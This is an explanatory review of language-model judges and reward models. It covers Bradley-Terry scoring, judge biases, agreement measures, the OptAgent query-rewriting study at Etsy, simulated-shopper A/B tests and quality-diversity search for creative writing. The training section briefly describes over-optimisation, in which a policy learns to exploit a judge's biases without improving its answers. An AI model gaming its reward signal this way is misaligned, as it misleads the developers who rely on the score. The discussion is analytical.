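# Language-model judges as a substitute for a reward function when human preferences are not written down

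## Background: reward models, judges and fitness scores

A large language model can be instructed to assess an answer and return a score or a verdict, much as a human rater would. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this practice, usually known as "LLM-as-a-judge", the dominant way of evaluating language models. Developers can also use the judge to select the highest-scoring of several outputs, or to train a model to produce high-scoring outputs. An older method takes the score from a reward model, a network trained on records of which outputs people chose. Both methods substitute for a computable statement of what people want, which nobody has.

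Online shopping shows why that statement is missing. *OptAgent* (Handa, Blincoe et al., 2025) studies query rewriting at the marketplace Etsy, where software replaces a shopper's words with words that should bring up better products. Queries are often short, ambiguous or misspelt, and the shopper may care about things the query leaves out, such as fast shipping or good reviews. A program can check code by running tests, or a sum by comparing it with the correct answer, but it has no such test or answer for a rewritten query. Yet a shopper who saw the results of two rewrites side by side could usually say which page she liked better. People have a latent preference when they would choose one output over another, but that choice is neither written as a rule nor computable by a program.

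### Learning a score from recorded choices

People's choices reveal preferences they haven't written down, so the older method collects those choices. A labeller reads a prompt with two outputs and marks the better one. InstructGPT is the OpenAI system whose training recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT. Its labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

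To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is written as p = e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose output A has a score of 2 and output B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

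A scalar reward model is a network that supplies the r. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the text and returns one number. For each recorded choice they compute the loss

L = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and adjust the weights to make it smaller. In the example above the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The push on the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. It is thus 0.27 in the first case, which widens the gap a little, and 0.73 in the second, which narrows it a good deal more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It draws the practical consequence that developers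 should check a reward model on pairs held back from training, and should not read its raw score as an amount of value.

The formula rests on assumptions that are often violated, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Preferences must be transitive, a single number must capture them, and they must not depend on who did the labelling. The last assumption would fail if, for example, half of Etsy's shoppers wanted the cheapest item and the other half wanted the handmade one. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would give both items about the same score, as it would if every shopper were indifferent. Ranking either item first would serve half of the shoppers badly, even though the model had fitted the data correctly.

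### Asking a model instead

A simulated judge is a language model that follows instructions on how to judge, without the recorded choices or any further training for the task. The best-known instructions come from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark from 2023. Under these instructions, the model must act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers and consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. It must not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the result. The model first writes a short explanation, then chooses A, B or a tie.

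MT-Bench uses pairwise judging, in which the judge chooses the better of two outputs. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise judging with tasks that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's proof. Scoring ten candidates takes ten pointwise calls, but ten candidates form 45 pairs, though a tournament need not compare them all. However, a pointwise judge has to apply the same standard in every call, whereas a pairwise judge sees both outputs together. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also notes a listwise form, in which the judge handles several outputs at once.

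In checklist judging, the judge receives a list of separate yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a poem rhymes or mentions the sea, and the score is the number, or weighted share, that the output meets. A rubric uses graded levels in place of yes and no. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that awarding points against defined criteria differs from comparing two answers in a way that matters for the known biases of judges. Rubrics do not eliminate bias, however. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that a rubric's list of possible scores works like a multiple-choice question, and that models favour options at particular positions in the list. A person or a model must also write requirements that match what people like.

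Every form of language-model judge assumes that the model has already learned what people like. A scalar reward model is trained on the recorded choices of identifiable people. They may be the wrong people, but the model can be checked against their choices. A simulated judge has only its prompt and its general training, so when it is told to value creativity, it applies a notion of creativity that nobody has inspected. The assumption has held up fairly well for ordinary chat answers. In the original MT-Bench work, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. It is less clear whether this holds for matters of taste. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges on questions with reference answers, and they caution that their results may not hold where a judge stands in for human perception, for example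 in judging whether a lay reader would find an explanation helpful.

Developers can also train a language model specifically to judge. This generative reward model writes out a verdict, often after some written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off: a scalar reward model compresses the whole evaluation into one number with very little computation, while a generative one may write hundreds of tokens before it decides. A language-model judge can also replace human labellers in supplying the choices used to train a reward model, an arrangement called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

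### Searching with a score and training on it

Search uses the score to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. The simplest form, best-of-N, generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score doesn't affect the choice. Search has to repeat this computation for every new task, because each query or poem needs its own candidates and judgments.

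Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model or judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that outputs scoring above average become more probable and those below average less so. After many thousands of such steps the policy produces high-scoring text at the first attempt. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

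objective = expected score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from those of the model it started as, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy. If developers optimise the score for long enough, they may reach over-optimisation, the point past which the score keeps rising while the rating from a gold evaluator falls. A gold evaluator is a more trusted human or model used only to check the optimisation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a simulated judge may learn to exploit the judge's biases without improving its answers.

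Unlike best-of-N, an evolutionary algorithm builds new candidates from the good ones as well as keeping them. A fitness score determines which candidates survive. Handa and colleagues use a population of five queries. Suppose a shopper has typed "gift dad fishing" and a language model has written five fuller versions. The simulated judge scores all five, and the best three pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill each of the two remaining places, the algorithm picks two parents, and with probability 0.7 a language model crosses them over, so "personalised fishing gift for dad" and "engraved tackle box" might yield "personalised tackle box for dad". With probability 0.1 a query also undergoes mutation, a small change such as a synonym or a different word order. The judge then scores the new generation. After four generations the system returns the highest-scoring query found at any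 stage.

Handa and colleagues chose this method partly because their fitness score is noisy. They argue that a search that improves a single candidate can get stuck after one misleading score, whereas a population-based search keeps several candidates at once. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the rule that preserves good candidates also preserves those that scored well by chance. A query that the judge overrated can therefore pass its wording on to the next generation.

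### When people supplied the fitness score

Breeding outputs by preference is an older idea than language models. In interactive evolutionary computation, the program varies a set of images, sounds or designs, and a person acts as the fitness function by picking or rating the ones to breed from in each generation. The person applies their preference directly, so it doesn't have to be written down, but the search can go no faster than they can judge the outputs.

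*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) is a recent descendant that tackles tasks where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as driving a simulated car or making a simulated body run or open doors. GPT-4 wrote a population of reward functions as short Python programs, and each program was used to train a separate controller. Human evaluators then watched pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better behaviour in each pair. Their choices were converted into fitness scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry. Evaluators also ticked boxes for what had gone well or badly, and this feedback was included in the prompts for GPT-4 to mutate the programs and cross them over.

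The search ran for seven generations of 16 programs. In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs apiece, for about 1,400 judgments in all. Evaluators who had taken no part in the search then compared the winners, which is the right kind of test. In driving, the controller evolved from human choices reached an Elo of 1575, compared with 1529 for the same search guided by a hand-written fitness formula, 1397 for an expert's reward function and 1586 for a human driver. Under the standard Elo formula, the 46-point lead over the hand-written fitness formula means winning about 57% of direct comparisons. That gain is modest and rests on only two random seeds. With a language model in place of the ten evaluators, the search no longer has to wait for people, but it inherits the model's errors.

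### Known errors of judges

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Testers show the judge the same pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues, who compared 21 judges in March and April 2026, measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose the first answer either about 69% or about 31% of the time. Qwen also repeated its verdicts almost perfectly when asked again, so a judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

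Newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues counted the verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places, then subtracted those that flipped when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was 37 and 21 per hundred for two judges from 2024, and no more than 6 for any of five models from 2026. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose judges include several older and smaller models, the first answer still had the advantage on every criterion and in every language tested. Asking in both orders and averaging cancels the effect but takes twice as many calls. A search that skips this step and always shows its current best candidate first will tend to keep that candidate.

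Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words contribute. Findings depend on how it is measured. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no correlation, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues padded an answer and checked whether the verdict changed. The five judges from 2026 penalised padding enough to reject better answers because of it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Neither test compares judges with people, who may also prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, which does make that comparison, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than humans did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. This gap is the relevant measure for a judge that replaces people, since a judge with no length preference would misrepresent readers who have one.

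Self-preference bias, also called self-enhancement, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies the related preference for models of the same family, describes using tasks with checkable answers, so that testers can tell whether a win was deserved. Latent preferences can't be checked this way. Within a single search, where one model writes every candidate, self-preference in the strict sense gives no candidate an advantage over the others. It can still bias a later comparison in which the same judge compares the winner with something a person wrote.

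### Measures of agreement

Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output that people picked. Guessing gives 50%. Researchers often leave out pairs that people called a tie. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 88% on RewardBench, a collection of chosen and rejected answers, and 67% on the harder JudgeBench.

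When judges give scores on a scale, researchers report the correlation with human scores. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it doesn't change if a judge scores every output two points too high. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of scores, which suits a search that only needs the order of the outputs. The baseline for either is the correlation between people. Handa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.552 between their simulated shoppers and human annotators, slightly above the 0.532 between independent human annotations.

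Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label. If judge and human agree on 85% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. Now let them mark checklist items, and let both say "yes" 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, and the same 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

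Kappas from different studies need to be compared carefully. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human verdicts on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but reached a kappa of only 0.511, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But at the chance level they assume, one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The remaining difference probably comes from ties, which their accuracy figure excludes and their kappa seems to include.

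## Simulated shoppers that score search queries: OptAgent at Etsy

In OptAgent, Handa and colleagues use simulated shoppers to decide which of five rewritten queries is best when there is no real shopper to ask. The simulated shoppers search Etsy with each rewrite, assess the products that come back and choose what to buy. The results become the fitness score for OptAgent's genetic algorithm.

### From a page of products to a score

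All five simulated shoppers are the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same instructions. They differ only in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, which is set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Each shopper submits the rewritten query to Etsy's search engine and discards the advertisements on the first page of results, which holds about 60 products. For every remaining product, it collects the title, description, image, price, rating, shipping details and first four reviews.

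The model assesses one product per call. It writes a short summary of the product's good and bad points, then labels it irrelevant (−1), partially relevant (0) or fully relevant (1). An example in the prompt shows how strict it should be. If a shopper searches for a chess set from the House of Staunton, a good wooden set from another maker is only partially relevant. After labelling the whole page, a simulated shopper receives a list of the products with their prices and summaries, and chooses which to buy. The prompt contains instructions to buy a reasonable number and to "act like a real customer", but no budget.

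The labels are averaged over the five shoppers and combined with the value of the purchases:

F = 0.5 · s10 + 0.4 · s_a + 0.1 · (1 − e^(−0.02 · spend))

Here s10 is the average label of the first ten products, s_a is the average for the whole page, and spend is in dollars. The exponential makes each extra dollar add less to the score. The first $40 adds 0.055, the next $40 adds 0.025, and spending can add at most 0.1 in total.

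Suppose a rewrite has s10 = 0.8 and s_a = 0.6, and the simulated shoppers spend $40. Its score is 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.055 = 0.695. If they spent $80 on the same page, the score would rise by 0.025, to 0.720. Raising s10 by 0.05 would have the same effect. Each of the five shoppers labels the first ten products, so that increase is equivalent to moving two or three of the 50 labels up a step.

In their prompt, Handa and colleagues ask whether a product is relevant to "the searched query", which could mean either the shopper's own words or the rewrite. A rewrite that drifts away from the shopper's words loses points under the first reading, but under the second the algorithm can gain points by drifting towards queries that Etsy's search engine answers easily. For example, "gift dad fishing" could become "fishing mug", which would return a page of mugs that are all fully relevant to the rewrite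 but useless to a shopper who wanted a tackle box. Handa and colleagues mention both queries when they describe the method, which suggests the first reading, but their pseudocode passes only the rewrite to the scoring function.

### Whose preference the spending term represents

The relevance terms attempt to measure what the shopper wants, but the spending term is harder to defend as such a measure. Whether a shopper buys is informative, since a buyer has probably found a product worth its price, but F rewards how much she spends. A shopper who would have been happy with a $40 gift is no better off if the page leads her to spend $80, although the seller and the marketplace are. Handa and colleagues openly describe the term as a minor objective of boosting sales. F therefore combines the shopper's and the platform's interests in one number, with weights that the designers chose themselves.

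Relevance supplied 97% of the gain in fitness in the first generation, and the share from purchases reached only about 6% by the last. For queries about a film or television franchise, the purchase value fell for two generations while relevance rose, so the two objectives can conflict. The purchase term can still decide a close comparison, because OptAgent's average lead over the next-best method is 0.024, about as much as the score would gain if spending doubled from $40 to $80.

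### Results on 1,000 queries

Handa and colleagues tested OptAgent on 1,000 real Etsy queries, which they divided into five groups. Head queries are the most popular 4%, torso queries are the next 26%, and tail queries are the remaining 70%. The other two groups are queries about franchises and queries in languages other than English. The researchers compared OptAgent with the shopper's original query, with a single rewrite by the language model, and with best-of-N, where the simulated shoppers scored eight rewrites.

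| Queries | Original query | Single rewrite | Best of eight | OptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.766 |
| Torso | 0.574 | 0.534 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Tail | 0.498 | 0.484 | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| Franchise | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.776 | 0.797 |
| Not in English | 0.719 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| All | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

A single rewrite scored worse than the original query. The language model can misread what the shopper meant, and a single attempt leaves no way to catch the mistake. Scoring eight attempts and keeping the best raised the average from 0.610 to 0.720, which is about 82% of OptAgent's total gain. The genetic algorithm contributed the rest. If only relevance had changed, OptAgent's lead over the original query would be equivalent to about nine products on a page of 60 moving up one relevance label, and its lead over the best of eight rewrites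 would be equivalent to one or two.

The main results are improvements of 21.98% over the original query and 3.36% over best-of-eight. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale. If the labels had been 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1, every score would be 0.9 higher, and the same results would be improvements of 8.9% and 1.5%.

Handa and colleagues report the largest percentage improvement over the original for tail queries, 28.67%, and suggest that evolutionary search is especially effective for rare queries. But tail queries started from the lowest score, which makes any gain look larger as a percentage. Torso queries gained more in absolute terms, 0.164 compared with 0.143. Gains on tail queries still matter because many older systems learn to rewrite queries from records of past searches, and rare queries have few such records. OptAgent doesn't need them, so a gain of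 ordinary size is more valuable for these queries.

Handa and colleagues ran an ablation, removing mutation and crossover separately and then together, to find where the gain came from. The score fell from 0.744 to 0.742 without mutation, to 0.699 without crossover, and to 0.697 without either, which amounts to best-of-five. They conclude that crossover matters far more than mutation, and suggest that language models are poor at rephrasing a query on their own. A simpler explanation is that mutation happens only 10% of the time. Without crossover, nine in ten of the supposedly new queries are copies of their parents, and a whole search produces fewer than one new query on average. The ablation therefore can't separate the benefit of combining two good queries from the benefit of scoring more queries.

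The comparison with best-of-eight has a similar problem. Handa and colleagues say that OptAgent considers eight queries on average, but it scores five queries in each of four generations, which makes 20 evaluations of a results page, including repeat evaluations of the survivors. Best-of-N improved from 0.697 with five rewrites to 0.720 with eight, a gain almost as large as OptAgent's lead. If the rewrites' scores followed a normal distribution, about 14 rewrites would be enough to match OptAgent's 0.744. The true number may be higher, because one model's rewrites tend to resemble each other. The experiments didn't include a best-of-20 baseline, which would have used the same number of page evaluations as OptAgent.

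These evaluations account for nearly all of the cost. For one results page, each of the five shoppers makes about 60 product assessments and one purchase decision, for a total of 305 model calls. Twenty evaluations take 6,100 calls, and writing the queries takes another nine. Handa and colleagues put the cost at about $8 per query, or $8,000 for the test set. Reusing the scores of queries that survive from one generation to the next would remove nearly half of the calls, but the process would still be much too slow to run while a customer waits, so a marketplace would have to prepare its rewrites in advance. The $8 might be reasonable for a popular query, but it is hard to justify for a rare one that may never come up again.

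### What the human check validates

All of these results are values of F, the same score that guided the search. OptAgent found queries with a higher F than methods that searched less or not at all. This shows that the genetic algorithm optimises F effectively, but it would do so equally well if F measured something shoppers didn't care about. The comparison also favours methods that select high-scoring queries over the original query, because selection keeps overrated queries as well as good ones. Averaging 300 labels per page removes much of the random error, but it can't remove errors that all five simulated shoppers share.

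Handa and colleagues give two examples of such errors. For the query "bridesmaid green wine tumbler", the simulated shopper lowered the score of a suitable tumbler because green was available only in a dropdown menu, which the software couldn't read. For a search on the novelist Freida McFadden, it lowered the score of a relevant product that had no reviews yet. If the second error is common, the algorithm will favour rewrites that return established listings, and new sellers will lose out even when they sell what the shopper wanted.

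The study used human labels to check the evaluation agents. Graduate students and e-commerce experts labelled the products in 287 query-product pairs as fully relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Two people labelled each pair, and they agreed 64.1% of the time. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.532 with each other, while the simulated shoppers' ratings had a correlation of 0.552 with the average of the two. The study did not test the final result with a gold evaluator. People could have compared the page for the original query with the page for OptAgent's rewrite, or Etsy could have measured real clicks and purchases.

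It may look as though the simulated shoppers agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but the comparison is uneven. An average of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to predict. If two annotators have a correlation of r, a third annotator of the same quality should correlate with their average at

r / √((1 + r) / 2) = 0.532 / √0.766 = 0.61.

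The simulated shoppers' 0.552 is slightly below this. With 287 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The result supports the claim that the model can tell relevant products from irrelevant ones about as well as an annotator can.

That claim is narrower than the one OptAgent depends on. The annotators rated products for relevance and didn't say what they would buy, so the spending term was never checked against human judgments. They also rated single products, whereas the genetic algorithm has to rank whole pages returned by similar rewrites of the same query. A correlation pooled over many queries can be high even if the ranking within each query is poor. The annotators also hadn't typed the queries themselves. If a shopper wanted fast shipping and didn't say so, an annotator could only guess, just as the model did, so the check didn't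 cover the unstated preferences that motivated the project.

### Temperatures in place of personas

Many simulations give each agent a persona, a short biography that the model must act out. Handa and colleagues decided against personas after finding that they could produce prejudice. One of their examples is Michael, a 41-year-old software engineer who likes durable products and looks for sustainable and ethical brands. The simulated Michael considered an action figure that matched his search, was affordable and came with fast, free shipping. The model's output nevertheless included the objection that a product from China might not meet his standards for quality and ethical sourcing, although nothing in his biography mentioned China.

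This is a real problem, although a single example doesn't show how common it is. Some actual shoppers avoid products from certain countries, and an accurate simulation of them would do the same. The marketplace has to decide whether its search results should cater to that preference. Removing the personas replaces that decision with the model's default preferences. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the model's underlying biases in place.

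OptAgent instead varies the temperature between shoppers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would label a product fully relevant with probability 0.70, partially relevant with probability 0.25 and irrelevant with probability 0.05. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities are squared and rescaled to add up to 1, becoming about 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. At temperature 0, the model always chooses "fully relevant". The most likely label is the same at all three temperatures, and only its probability changes. The real system is more complicated because the model writes a summary before it chooses a label, and a higher temperature can change which points it mentions. But all five shoppers start from the same instructions and the same learned associations.

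Varying the temperature therefore shows how uncertain the model is, not how much people differ. One person shopping for a wedding next week may care most about fast delivery, while another will wait a month for an engraved gift, and both know what they want. None of the five simulated shoppers is given circumstances like these, and changing the temperature doesn't supply them. If tastes are divided, five similar opinions can make a score look more reliable without making it represent more people.

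The ensemble may still help by averaging out random errors. Handa and colleagues argue that several agents give a more robust score than a single judge, but their ablation doesn't compare five shoppers with one. That comparison matters because using one shopper would cut scoring calls from 6,100 to 1,220.

### Tests against real shoppers

Companies can find out directly what customers prefer by running an A/B test, in which they randomly show each customer one of two versions of a page and compare what the two groups do. Researchers can run simulated shoppers on the same two versions and see whether they predict the result.

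Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENT A/B*, simulated a test of the filter panel on Amazon, the list of options for narrowing down search results. The new version hid options that had little to do with the search. They gave personas to 1,000 agents based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assigned half to each version, while Amazon ran the same test on 2 million people. On the existing version, people and agents behaved quite differently:

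| Average per session | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products clicked | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filters used | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The agents searched less than a quarter as often as people, looked at far fewer products and bought more. They acted as if they had come to complete a task, whereas many people were browsing. This matters for OptAgent because its simulated shoppers also decide whether to buy. If they are too willing to buy, the spending term will reflect the prices on the page more than the shopper's interest.

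Lu and colleagues also report that agents and people responded to the new filter panel in the same direction, but the evidence is thin. Of the 500 agents in each group, 403 made a purchase with the old panel and 414 with the new one. They call this difference statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51, but a standard test on these counts gives about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. Even if the direction was the same, a random guess would have matched it half the time. The paper gives no purchase figures for the people who saw the new panel, so readers can't check how closely the two results agreed.

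Later work has tried to measure behaviour more closely. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) distinguishes believability (how human an agent seems to an observer) from accuracy (how closely its actions match what people did), and measures accuracy using 31,865 real shopping sessions. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), Tang, Mi and colleagues observe that simulators trained to copy one action at a time often explore too much or too little over a whole session. OptAgent avoids some of these difficulties because its shoppers read a single results page and don't navigate. They are also more likely to buy products near the top of the page, which Handa and colleagues count in their favour because real shoppers do the same, but position bias could produce the same pattern.

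A simulated shopper is useful if it can predict which version people will prefer, even if it doesn't copy every click. Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, tested this at Shopify, a company that provides software for online shops. They studied 20 shops that had changed their visual design and asked whether customers became more or less likely to add products to their cart. For each shop, 600 agents browsed both designs. The agents' personas came from records of how that shop's customers behaved, including how price-sensitive they were and how many products they looked at.

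These agents predicted the right direction for 69% of shops, and the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.64. Agents with a shopping goal but no persona did no better than chance, at 52%, with a correlation of 0.27. Agents with personas from similar shops reached 62%, also with a correlation of 0.27. The version without personas is the closest to OptAgent's design, since it runs the same model many times without giving the runs different tastes. However, those agents also ran out of steps more often, so part of their failure was in navigation. The sample was only 20 shops, so the difference between 69% and 52% is three or four shops.

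The number of agents mattered too. When Castelo and colleagues drew 50 agents from each of two identical simulations, the two samples agreed on the direction of the change for only about 51% of shops. With 700 agents, they agreed for about 73%. OptAgent's relevance scores should be steadier than this because they average hundreds of labels, but its spending term depends on only five purchase decisions per page. A later version of the Shopify system, described in *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), let the agents see screenshots as well as the text and structure of each page. It predicted the right direction 77% of the time.

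Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, found a similar advantage for personas at Amazon. They used 40 past tests of visual designs, 20 that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions. A language model wrote 935 personas from anonymised records of customer activity, and each simulated customer saw two designs together and rated each from 1 to 10.

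| Method | Click tests predicted correctly | Subscription tests predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 935 detailed personas | 75% | 80% |
| Same personas, age, income and other demographics only | 65% | 30% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| No persona | 45% | 65% |

The improvement came from detailed records of what customers had done. A brief demographic description was not enough, and on subscription tests it did worse than guessing. These results don't directly compare personas with OptAgent's temperatures, since the version without a persona was a single call at temperature 0. Each percentage comes from only 20 tests and has a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers had also removed tests without a clear winner, so the figures apply to the easier cases.

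The same experiment raises a concern about OptAgent's pointwise scoring, in which each item is rated separately. When the simulated customers rated designs this way, accuracy fell to 40% on click tests and 45% on subscription tests. Benomar and colleagues suspect that separate ratings don't follow a consistent scale. OptAgent's task may be easier, because a product's relevance to a query is more definite than a design's appeal. The size of the effect also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku, a smaller model, separate ratings were right in 65% of the 40 tests, compared with 70% for side-by-side ratings.

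High accuracy can be misleading. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried to predict the results of 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop. They gave each of 1,000 agents the profile of a real customer who had taken part. The agents predicted the right direction 70% of the time, much as in the other studies. But most of the real effects were positive, so always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were also so small that repeating a test on real customers would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the agents had predicted anything, especially since the agents tended to predict positive effects.

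The agents also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. A real customer may barely notice a new banner, but a model that has just been asked about the banner focuses on it. A simulation that exaggerates every difference equally can still rank two options correctly. However, OptAgent adds relevance and spending together, so if its shoppers exaggerate one more than the other, the weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 no longer produce the balance the designers intended. Hut and Masoero corrected much of the exaggeration by comparing the agents' predictions with what the same customers had done before the test. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. The correction requires records of real behaviour, which are scarce for the rare queries that OptAgent is meant to help.

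Castelo and colleagues propose that simulated shoppers could eventually guide an automated search for better shop designs, as they already guide OptAgent's search for better queries. Hut and Masoero warn that even using simulated shoppers to decide which ideas get a real test is risky. Infrequent customers and underrepresented groups leave less data, so a simulation is likely to represent them poorly. If the company drops an idea that would have helped these customers because it did badly in simulation, it never runs the test that would have revealed the mistake.

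## Judging creative writing: Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback and later tests of taste

OptAgent's search returns a single query, because a shopper needs only one page of results. Someone who asks for a short story may want several to choose from, and a search with one fitness score is bad at supplying them. If the highest-scoring story so far is a horror story, most of its descendants will be horror stories too, and a romance survives only if it outscores them. A single score also has to rank happy and tragic endings the same way for everyone, even though readers differ in which they want.

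Quality-diversity search compares each output only with others of its own kind. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version from 2015, the designer picks one or two features in which outputs should differ and divides their range into a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best output of its kind found so far. At every step the algorithm picks a stored output at random, makes a variation of it, scores the variation and assigns it to a cell. It stores the variation if that cell is empty or replaces the existing output if the variation scores higher. A mediocre romance can therefore stay in the grid alongside much better horror stories, and variations of it may lead to a good romance later.

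Designers used to need a program to compute both the features and the quality. A program can sort simulated robots by height and mass, but nobody has a formula for how tragic an ending is. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to assess both features and quality.

### How a text gets its score and its cell

Bradley and colleagues asked the model whether a text was of high quality or fitted the requested topic, and told it to reply yes or no. They computed the score from the probabilities the model gave to the two words, so a text with 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no" scores about 0.9. Texts that would all receive a "yes" can therefore still get different scores. However, the score measures how sure the model is that a text passes, not how good the text is. A conventional story that is plainly on topic could score 0.999, and a stranger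 but better one 0.97.

The model's answer to a similar question determines which cell a text goes in. For opinion pieces, the model chose between "positive" and "negative", and its probabilities for the two answers placed the text in one of 20 cells along a scale. Cells of equal width matched human impressions of the texts poorly, so the researchers made those near the ends much narrower. One cell covers 0.2 to 0.5, while another covers only 0.995 to 1.

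The algorithm makes a new text by putting a few existing texts into a prompt one after another, typically starting with "Here is a random example of", and having a language model continue the series. The main experiments used a writing model with 13 billion parameters. Every run started from three hand-written examples.

### Results on the judge's own scale

The main experiments covered opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and short stories about a spy and a politician. The opinions varied from negative to positive. The stories varied from romance to horror, from a happy ending to a tragic one, or on both scales. Combining the two scales made a grid of 100 cells. The researchers ran each experiment for 2,000 steps with each of five random seeds.

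"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" compared its method with four controls. One sampled repeatedly from a fixed prompt containing the hand-written examples, and another shuffled the order of those examples. A third added every new text to a growing pool and drew its examples from that pool. The last kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts in its pool, which makes it an ordinary search with one fitness score.

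The results are given as quality-diversity (QD) scores. A QD score is the sum of the best quality score in each cell, so the maximum is 20 for a single scale and 100 for the larger grid. Bradley and colleagues report that their method beat all four controls on this measure in every domain. It also filled a larger share of the cells, except where several methods filled the whole grid. The search with one fitness score did no better overall than sampling from a fixed prompt, and on the scale from romance to horror it often did worse.

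These controls were at a disadvantage because nothing steered them toward the kinds of text that the grid rewarded. A later experiment with poems added a fairer control. GPT-4 wrote the poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into five forms and five tones, so the highest possible QD score was 250. After 200 steps, the evolutionary search scored 130, compared with 76 for unguided poems and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. For the fairer control, Bradley and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen form and tone. This did as well as a version of their search that was also given a target form and tone, although the search did better with an older version of GPT-4. With a capable writing model, naming the desired kinds of text may provide most of the benefit.

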